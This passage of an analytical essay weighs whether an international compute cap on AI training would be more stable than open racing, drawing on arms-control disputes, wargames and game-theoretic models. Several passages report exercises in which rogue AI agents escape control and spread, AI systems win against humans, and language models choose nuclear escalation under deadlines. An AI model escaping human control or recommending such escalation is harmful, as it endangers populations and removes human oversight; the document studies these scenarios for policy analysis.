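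A 1997 dispute over a suspected Russian nuclear test went better. On 16 August, instruments detected a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Satellites had recently shown activity at the site, and Russia had signed a treaty the year before that banned all nuclear tests. American officials suspected a test and asked Moscow to explain. But seismologists outside the government calculated that the event took place under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and noticed a smaller shock a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. The CIA consulted a panel of outside experts and announced in early November, 11 weeks after the event, that it had not been nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site.

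Each of the two signals made the other look more suspicious. The activity at the site may well have been preparation for small experiments that the treaty allowed, and it would have attracted little notice without the tremor. If officials had treated the signals as independent alarms, the table above would have put the chance of a violation at 81%.

In August 1998 newspapers reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Officials feared that it would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement to freeze the country's plutonium programme. North Korea at first demanded a large payment for access. After months of talks, in which the United States promised more food aid, American inspectors entered the site in May 1999. They found mostly empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor or an extraction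 plant.

That inspection settled the question about Kumchang-ri, but North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. An accusation about one site can be false even when the state is cheating at another. Similarly, clearing a suspected data centre would not rule out violations elsewhere.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the worst example. Iraq had suspended its programmes for making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies nonetheless concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the agencies were not surprised to find little direct evidence. Their suspicion was reasonable at first, but they then gave too little weight to the absence of evidence.

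The US government also misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors. The sites Saddam Hussein guarded most closely included his palaces and the offices of his personal security service. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even with no weapons to hide. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts suggested he was worried about his own security.

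How much a refusal to admit inspectors should raise suspicion depends on how often an honest state would also refuse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheat would refuse 90% of the time. If an honest state would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 49%. If an honest state would refuse 60% of the time because it feared for its security, a refusal raises the chance only to 7%.

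UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had less than four months before the war. They found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and their leaders said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies chose the timetable themselves and were not responding to an imminent breakout. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam's rule, Iraq would have accepted them fully and there would have been no war. This may be too optimistic, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade or continued to doubt the inspectors.

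### Real violations that others disputed for years

Some accusations that look doubtful turn out to be true. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new missile-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was deep inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft, and some Western experts thought this might be true. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

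The accusers were right that the radar was a violation but less reliable about its purpose. Some American officials had feared that it would help direct a nationwide missile defence, but it seems to have been an ordinary warning radar that the Soviet government put in a forbidden place, apparently because it was cheaper to build there. A state might be similarly careless about a compute cap, for example by exceeding it to save money, and its rival could easily mistake this for a breakout.

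The Soviet biological weapons programme was much more dangerous and stayed hidden for longer. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described its enormous size. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Scientists then investigated in Sverdlovsk and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

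Meselson, who did most to discredit the yellow rain accusation, led that investigation. In the 1980s he had considered the contaminated meat story plausible, so the scepticism that served him well on yellow rain had made him too ready to believe an innocent explanation for Sverdlovsk. Requiring near certainty before acting would have protected the Soviet Union from the false yellow rain charge, but it would also have protected its biological weapons programme for more than a decade.

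These disputes are famous, so they can't show how often accusations are false, but they give some idea of how long it takes to find out whether one is. The Novaya Zemlya case was resolved the fastest, and it still took 11 weeks, even though the scientists had good instruments and didn't need permission to use them. A two-month breakout would have ended before the CIA announced its conclusion.

### What follows an accusation

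A falsely accused state can't prove its innocence by ending a violation it never committed. It can open more of its sites to inspection, but the information might help its rival attack them. It can refuse and look guilty. Or it can start cheating, on the reasoning that it is already being treated as a cheater and may as well get the benefits.

Frequent false accusations can give a state a reason to cheat, because it expects to be punished even if it complies. Suppose an accused state suffers penalties worth 50 units, while a secret breakout would gain it 30. If its rivals would accuse it 90% of the time when it cheated and 10% of the time when it complied, cheating would add 40 units to its expected penalties. That is more than the 30 it would gain, so it does better to comply. If its rivals became more suspicious and accused it 95% of the time when it cheated and 60% of the time when it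 complied, cheating would add only 17.5 units, and breaking out would be worthwhile.

Even a correct accusation can have this result if the response is badly chosen. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had a secret uranium programme, which was broadly true, though they later expressed less confidence about how far it had got. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel shipments they had promised under the 1994 agreement. By January 2003 North Korea had responded by expelling inspectors and announcing that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then restarted the plutonium plants the inspectors had been watching. The plutonium programme was much closer to success than the uranium programme, which was still years away, and North Korea tested its first bomb, made with plutonium, in 2006.

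An attack can also end the inspections that could show whether the next suspicion is true. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country for obstructing inspections, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The United States therefore made its 2002 judgement about Iraq when no UN inspector had worked there since 1998. Under a compute cap, a state bombed over a false alarm might also move its remaining chips to undeclared sites, which would be a real violation even if it trained nothing there.

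Without inspectors, each alarm would be weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose the detection rate fell from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30%. Each alarm would then double the odds of cheating instead of multiplying them by nine. A government that started at 5% and wanted to be 90% sure would need eight alarms instead of three. At one check a month, that would take eight months. Daley notes that inspectors who detect a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning.

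## What crisis exercises show about decisions under time pressure

No government has had to respond to an AI breakout, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In these exercises, often called wargames or tabletop exercises, players take the roles of leaders or their advisers, hear about a crisis and decide what to do. Their discussions show which facts players dispute and which options they turn to. The exercises are weaker evidence of what a real government would do, and most so far involve countries that never agreed to a compute cap.

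### A Chinese crash programme

RAND's Day After AGI exercises take two hours and have 10 to 16 players, who usually act as the US president's senior national security advisers. They hear a briefing, discuss options and recommend a course of action. The organisers then advance the scenario, usually making the situation worse, and the players make new recommendations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

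Players often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving them access to classified data. They disagreed about riskier steps. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a real advantage took options that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability with China more seriously. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI endangering humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who put safety first would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

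Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them, like agreeing on a response in advance, saves time but leaves less chance to catch an error.

These results fit the theory that fear of being second makes people less willing to wait. They don't show that a shorter deadline causes aggression, because all six groups had the same scenario. The players judged for themselves how much time they had, and a player who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to see an emergency and to recommend a forceful response. A compute cap would settle part of the argument by defining a violation in FLOP, but officials could still disagree about how dangerous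 the resulting system would be.

Players had similar disagreements in another RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to build similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 participants. The players debated what should count as a threshold for deterrence or escalation, and whether AI had changed biological weapons fundamentally or just made them easier to build. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would give a government more time.

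### Choosing a response before knowing the attacker

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots, disrupts water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players can consider taking military action against suspected states or shutting down digital systems to contain the damage. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

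Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs with 50 players in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In every run the players tried to work out who was to blame, because each answer called for a different response:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to preempt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
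| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. If a group believed there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that it was a rogue AI and a 20% chance that it was terrorists, acting on the most likely explanation would be wrong half the time. In this scenario, it would also have antagonised China, whose help the United States was about to need.

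Because players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. A negative response margin would put similar pressure on a government that suspected a breakout. But the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI.

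Steps like these may be harder to find in a dispute over a compute cap, where even moving chips to safety can look like preparing to train.

Other games have varied how sure players could be about an attacker. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes one scenario in which a cyberattack poisons thousands of people in Chicago as China appears ready to invade Taiwan, and intelligence agencies blame China with low confidence. In another, the agencies blame Iran with high confidence for destroying the Hoover Dam. When researchers asked afterwards, "Are we at war?", players gave mixed answers. The two scenarios can't show how much certainty matters by itself, because a player might hesitate over Chicago either because the evidence is weak or because China is a much more dangerous opponent than Iran.

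### Games about chips and Taiwan

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies racing to develop advanced AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

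The American team's choice is some evidence of how people behave when they want to hold back a rival without attacking it. The higher risk of invasion is not evidence of how people behave, because it was the moderator's judgement, not the result of anything the Chinese team did. Many tabletop games have this problem, because players make the choices but the people running the game decide most of the consequences.

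In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a Taiwan crisis exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the lawmakers played the United States, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played China. Over three moves, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that manages cargo. A side's attack or defence succeeded if it had at least three more tokens on the target than the other side.

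The lawmakers spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, closing or slowing them for three to five days. It later attacked undefended logistics software. CSIS thinks the attacker mainly gained time, because leaders had to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war while American forces waited to move. Defense One (2026) reports that participants also had to judge whether moving US forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

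The delay is relevant to AI breakouts, although the game wasn't about a rival's AI programme. A government with an 85-day response margin could lose five days and still stop a breakout. With a three-day margin, it would run out of time, so it might want to act as soon as its networks began to fail, when it would know least about the cause.

### Games in which countries agreed to pause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs tabletop games in which one player controls the AI systems and others play governments, companies and safety researchers. A player in two of these games has published a short account of them. In both games, players tried to negotiate a pause, with very different results.

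In the first exercise, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the human side won easily. The player thought China accepted the agreement because the alternative was an American victory in the race. China tried to promote a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States.

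In the second game, China was the worried and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. It had fewer chips and less influence, and it had little to offer an American government that did not share its fears. The AI systems won easily. At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month's output from its chip factories was now a larger share of the remaining computing power.

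An organiser thought China could have played more boldly. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, though, which left China little time.

These are one participant's reports of two games, and the roles largely determined how interested each government was in a deal. The reports suggest that a pause is easier to reach when the leading country wants it. They provide much less evidence about whether a pause would survive a crisis. The account of the first game contains no mention of either side suspecting the other of cheating or preparing to break out, and in the second game there was no agreement to break.

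### AI models as players

Researchers can run games between AI models many more times than games between people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a stated deadline, and the other nine did not.

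GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, became far more aggressive in the games with deadlines. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on the final turn chose a nuclear campaign that its opponent had not predicted.

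The other models did not all follow this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a median of about 850 with or without a deadline. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was erratic and was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, which it did by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because accidents built into the game made its actions more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

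A deadline in these games is a date after which a losing position becomes permanent. The end of a rival's training run might be similar for a government that fears the rival's dominance, so Payne's experiment is the closest yet to a test of how breakout time affects decisions. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain all of the change in the models' behaviour. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure was the main cause.

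AI players are also doubtful substitutes for people. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which five models played out a 14-day crisis. All five escalated at first, none later de-escalated, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. In another study, summarised in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Models released since then may behave differently.

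### How much the exercises prove

Few runs have been published. If all six Two Moonshots groups had recommended bypassing normal procedures, the true share of such groups that would do so could still plausibly be as low as 61%, because at that rate all six would do so about one time in 20. With four groups, as in Robot Insurgency, the share could be as low as 47%.

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations. But Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. The Robot Insurgency report therefore describes what players discussed and what they wished they had, but not how many would have attacked or waited. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, which is sensible for a discussion exercise but makes the runs harder to compare.

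Most of the players were American, and in the RAND exercises nobody played the Chinese government. The players could fear China's next move, but without a Chinese team to fear them in return, the exercises could not produce the spiral of mutual suspicion in Schelling's argument. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports three exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. Those involved criminals misusing an AI model, so they can't show whether Europeans would react differently to a rival state's breakout.

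The wargame format probably makes players too willing to act. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real life doesn't. Players who have set aside an afternoon for an exercise don't expect to spend it waiting for more evidence, and the scenario usually gets worse whatever they recommend. They also face no real consequences if their choice starts a war. But a two-hour game can't reproduce the exhaustion and fear of a real crisis, which might make leaders act more rashly than players do.

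### An experiment that would vary breakout time

None of these exercises changed the breakout time while keeping everything else the same. CSIS recommends games that vary warning time, among other things. An experiment on compute caps could do this fairly simply.

Every team would get the same scenario, in which a cap is in force, a crisis over Taiwan has begun, and a monitoring system has raised one alarm about the rival. Each team would need four months to detect a breakout, decide and respond. The organisers would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that a breakout takes 12 months, and the rest that it takes two. Each team could then wait, ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, prepare to train, resume training, sabotage the rival's data centres or bomb them.

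Before any discussion, each player would privately write down a choice and an estimate of the chance that the rival was about to move. This would help separate two possible effects of a short breakout time: players might think an attack or breakout is more likely, or they might act on a probability they would otherwise tolerate. In some games, the rival should be planning neither an attack nor a breakout, and the crisis should pass if the team waits. Players should know this is possible.

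Such an experiment would need far more teams than these exercises usually have. If 20% of teams moved first when the breakout time was 12 months and 50% did when it was two months, researchers would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 35%, they would need about 138 in each group. They would have to count teams rather than players, because people in the same room influence each other. Using small teams and a scripted rival would keep the cost down, and AI players could help with trial runs. At least some of the human teams should be Chinese.

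Which action the teams chose would matter as much as how many of them acted. Reiter's history of preemptive war suggests that few teams would bomb a data centre, even with two months left. If many teams resumed training instead, that would support the view that short breakout times are a greater threat to the cap than to peace.

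## Whether a compute cap is more stable than open racing

Most of the dangers described so far would also exist without a compute cap. Governments would still distrust each other, own the same chips and quarrel over Taiwan, but they would have no limits on training and no inspectors. The fair comparison is between a cap with a short breakout time and the race that would replace it. Nobody has observed either, so the comparison rests on reasoning, models and invented numbers.

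### The race that a cap would replace

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the winning system. War could start in several ways. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had hacked its forces, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

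In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that fierce competition makes four kinds of crisis more likely: a war between automated systems that escalates before humans can step in, a preemptive war, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack carried out with AI, and loss of control over an advanced system. He argues that competitors cut corners and that signs of this were already visible in 2025. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Three leading developers also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the speed-up.

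Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, compares the competitors to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who may crash long before they reach any destination. Racing also gives each side a reason to act first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each side would feel it had to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before its rival deployed one. Attacks on data centres are a danger in a race too, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM as a response to open bids for dominance, with no cap in place.

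But the alternative to a cap may be milder than this. If it is ordinary commercial competition, a cap would improve stability less. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are really racing to superintelligence. China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to build it first, and the United States repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, including by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could start one. A campaign for a cap could have the same effect, because its advocates have to convince leaders that the prohibited system would be extremely powerful. A leader who believes that but distrusts the treaty might decide to build the system.

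### What a cap could improve

The clearest benefit of a cap is delay. While members obey it, nobody gets an AI system that could cause the kind of sudden power shift Powell linked to war. Members can use the time to study how to control advanced AI, make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, or settle disputes that might lead to a crisis.

A cap would also relieve some of the pressure on governments to react to each other's progress. In a race, every new model or large data centre changes the estimate of who will win, and each government has to decide whether to respond. Suppose this happens ten times a year, with a 0.5% chance each time of a rash decision that leads to an attack. The risk of attack is then about 5% a year. If a cap replaced those ten decisions with two alarms a year, each with a 1% chance of such a decision, the risk would be about 2%, even though each alarm would be more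 dangerous than a single decision in the race.

Members would also have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation. Brundage sees a "critical distinction" between threatening force to uphold agreed standards and striking a rival when no standards exist. Without standards, the attacker alone decides what it will not tolerate, and the victim may not have known that its actions were intolerable. With agreed standards, a coalition could respond in steps, starting with restrictions on chip exports and trade and threatening military action only in extreme cases.

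Brundage is discussing rules on safety and security, but the distinction also applies to a compute cap. It makes enforcement look less like aggression and may prevent some violations. But it only covers responses to violations that have already occurred. With a breakout time of two weeks, a frightened government may want to attack while its rival is still complying, and it would then have no broken rule to cite. It may also attack over a false alarm and sincerely call this enforcement.

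### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence also give a reason not to race. The case depends on the winner gaining a decisive military advantage and on governments understanding this. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the leading project before it finishes.

They see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war:

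- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the country has no need to race either.
- It hides its progress. This would be difficult, because rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals expect to have a good chance of winning, so they prefer racing to attacking. The race is then so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

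Spying creates a similar problem for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, it may lose its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden leap in AI abilities, which would also be the hardest kind of progress to control.

This is a good argument against anyone who accepts both assumptions. It matters less to a government that wants a general lead in technology and doubts that superintelligence would be decisive. It also counts against a cap with a short breakout time, since a project worth attacking during a race would be equally worth attacking after a breakout, when rivals would have less time to notice it.

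Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice between racing and holding back is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each country, a race at 1 for each, racing alone at 2 and holding back alone at 0. By Schelling's formula, a country with these payoffs should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to race.

People who favour racing rank the outcomes differently. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes their view, models it with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for both racing and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs make racing the better choice whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides disagree about whether a country would be better off building superintelligence alone or living in a world where nobody had it, which depends largely on how dangerous the system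 would be to the country that built it.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. A cap that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, but a cap that left China two weeks from a breakout might not reduce that chance by much.

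### How a cap could make a crisis worse

A compute cap that is the same for everyone lets slower countries catch up, because the leader has to stop at the cap while they continue towards it. Suppose the leader in an open race is 180 days ahead. A rival that gains 20 days through secret work is still 160 days behind. If a cap has brought the two countries level, the same gain puts the rival 20 days ahead. Critics of nuclear disarmament worried similarly about a few hidden bombs in a disarmed world. But when two countries are level, neither starts with a lead for the other to fear, and either can quickly match a rival that it catches cheating.

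A cap could also turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden one, which by Powell's reasoning would make war more likely. In an open race, each new model might change the balance only slightly. Under a cap, the balance may barely change for years while chips accumulate, and then a breakout could shift it within weeks. This objection is much weaker if AI progress would be sudden even without a cap, for instance because AI systems began to do their own research.

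An agreed limit on compute makes enforcement more legitimate, but it also gives governments something to accuse each other of breaking. A rival's unexplained power use is worrying even in an open race, but under a cap it may also be evidence of a violation, and a leader who ignores it could look weak at home.

Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war depend largely on leaders dismissing superintelligence as science fiction and seeing a nuclear-armed rival's work on it as harmless. Cyberattacks or strikes might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme.

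These are good reasons to expect restraint today, but a cap would weaken some of them. Governments that had signed one would presumably take superintelligence seriously and no longer see prohibited training as harmless. Declared sites would also be easier to hit. Nuclear weapons would remain as strong a deterrent, so preventive war might still be unlikely, but it would be more likely than it is now.

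A cap may also be most likely to collapse when a collapse would do the most harm. A race that begins in peacetime gives governments some time to adjust. If a cap breaks down during a blockade of Taiwan, the race begins with armed forces on alert, inspectors shut out and large stocks of chips ready for use. But a blockade would be dangerous during an open race too, and by then both sides might have much more powerful AI than they would under a cap.

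### Arguments for going faster

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her case for a faster and more open race on what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. One country's efforts to protect itself can look like a threat to another, especially if neither can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. AI makes this worse because most progress is in code and data that outsiders can't count. Kreps cites 1945 to 1962 as a warning, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

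She also expects AGI to make leaders less likely to misjudge each other, because it could forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade and show how a rival might interpret either move. Delaying AGI would delay this benefit.

A cap would lengthen the uncertain period that Kreps fears. But her argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments and companies can see each other's test results, training scale and other signs of progress. A race gives them strong reasons to hide these things. Kreps accepts that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive may lose out. A monitored cap could well provide more of the information she wants than a race would.

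The Cold War example doesn't clearly support speed either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba came more than ten years later, so the uncertainty had not ended once both sides had the bomb. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within a decade. If it arrives that soon, the uncertain period could be fairly short even if nobody speeds up.

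Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should move as quickly as possible and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools and expertise. They argue that China would cheat while American law made American companies comply, and that slowing everyone down would help China because it is behind. They also think inspectors would have nothing useful to count, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

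They also point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it, and that the Soviet Union broke several arms control agreements. They add that a treaty can prevent the honest party from learning about a technology that a cheat is still studying. This is a real problem for a cap that bans much AI research, because the countries that obeyed it would be less able to recognise or counter what a violator built.

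Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time can't be inspected or capped. This argument works better against limits on how people use AI than against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Their own policy of denying chips to China also requires governments to track chips, including those already sold, and they describe how smuggling and cloud services have weakened existing export controls. If governments can't track chips well enough to enforce a cap, they will also have difficulty keeping chips from China.

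Denial could also add to the pressure for war. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and related technology could last five to ten years. During that time, the United States would see its advantage running out, and China would have reason to fear that it was about to fall permanently behind. Burdette and Demelash's work suggests that the country trying to keep its monopoly might be the more dangerous one.

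But if Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat and the United States would not, a cap could be worse for the United States than a race. Crises might be rare only because nobody noticed the violations until China had won.

### Two game models from RAND

RAND has published two models of the choice between restraint and competition. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, exactly one of two identical countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. The result depends on four numbers:

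- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of being second.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either one accelerates, for example because someone loses control of AI or the rivalry leads to war.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 50%.

If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x, so its expected gain, before the shared cost, is

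(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game.

To put numbers on this, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. Accelerating alone then gains a country 18 before the shared cost. The table shows what each outcome is worth to it:

| | If c is 10 | If c is 25 |
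|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 78 | 63 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 42 | 27 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 45 |

When c is 10, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 60 instead of 70. When c is 25, a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. But it must be fairly confident about that. Schelling's formula for these payoffs simplifies to

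p < 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c

which gives 1 − 18 ÷ 25, or 28%. If the country thinks its rival is more than 28% likely to accelerate, it should accelerate too. A coordination game makes restraint possible without making it safe.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that it doesn't arrive (a different p from the one in Schelling's formula). The countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let C be what each earns per round when both keep to the baseline, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint holds if

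((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

When c is 10, the term in square brackets is 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint must yield at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must yield at least 8 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer.

In practice, a country that accelerated would probably have better AI products to sell, so it might earn more even before AGI arrived. If it earned 1 more per round and AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each round, c would have to exceed 27 for restraint to hold. Expecting a long wait for AGI favors restraint only if restraint earns a country more than accelerating does in the meantime.

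Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past choices. For example, both could keep to the baseline until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is likely to be far off and mutual restraint gives each country a higher payoff per round than mutual acceleration. The countries also have to be able to detect acceleration and punish it before a breakout succeeds, because a successful breakout ends the game.

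This model has no option to attack, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with sabotage and, later, preemptive strikes. It begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

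The possibility of a strike makes waiting more dangerous, even if moving first becomes no more rewarding. Suppose that in the first model, with c still at 25, a country that accelerates can also attack its rival. If the rival has held back, the attacker still gets 63, but the victim gets 0 instead of 27. If both attack, each gets 40 instead of 45. A cautious country can then tolerate at most a 15% chance that its rival will move, down from 28%.

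Repetition can support restraint in the first model but makes competition worse in the second. Abraham and colleagues note that repetition does not help in a prisoner's dilemma if both countries know which round will be the last. Each will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The mere fact that the United States and China will have to deal with each other for years is therefore a weak reason to trust a cap.

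Neither model directly represents a compute cap. In Abraham and colleagues' model, even the baseline pace leads to AGI, whereas a cap would be meant to prevent AGI for as long as the cap lasted. Their model also assumes that both countries see the risks the same way. If the United States instead put c at 25 and China put it at 10, China would accelerate whatever the United States did. Knowing this, the United States would accelerate too, so the less worried government would determine the pace for both.

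### How long a cap would have to last

A race ends when somebody builds the system, but a cap may have to hold for decades. If the risk each year is r, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The earlier example produced a yearly risk of an attack of about 5% in a race and 2% under a cap. These totals assume that the risk stays the same from year to year:

| | Yearly risk | Duration | Total risk |
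|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 5 years | 23% |
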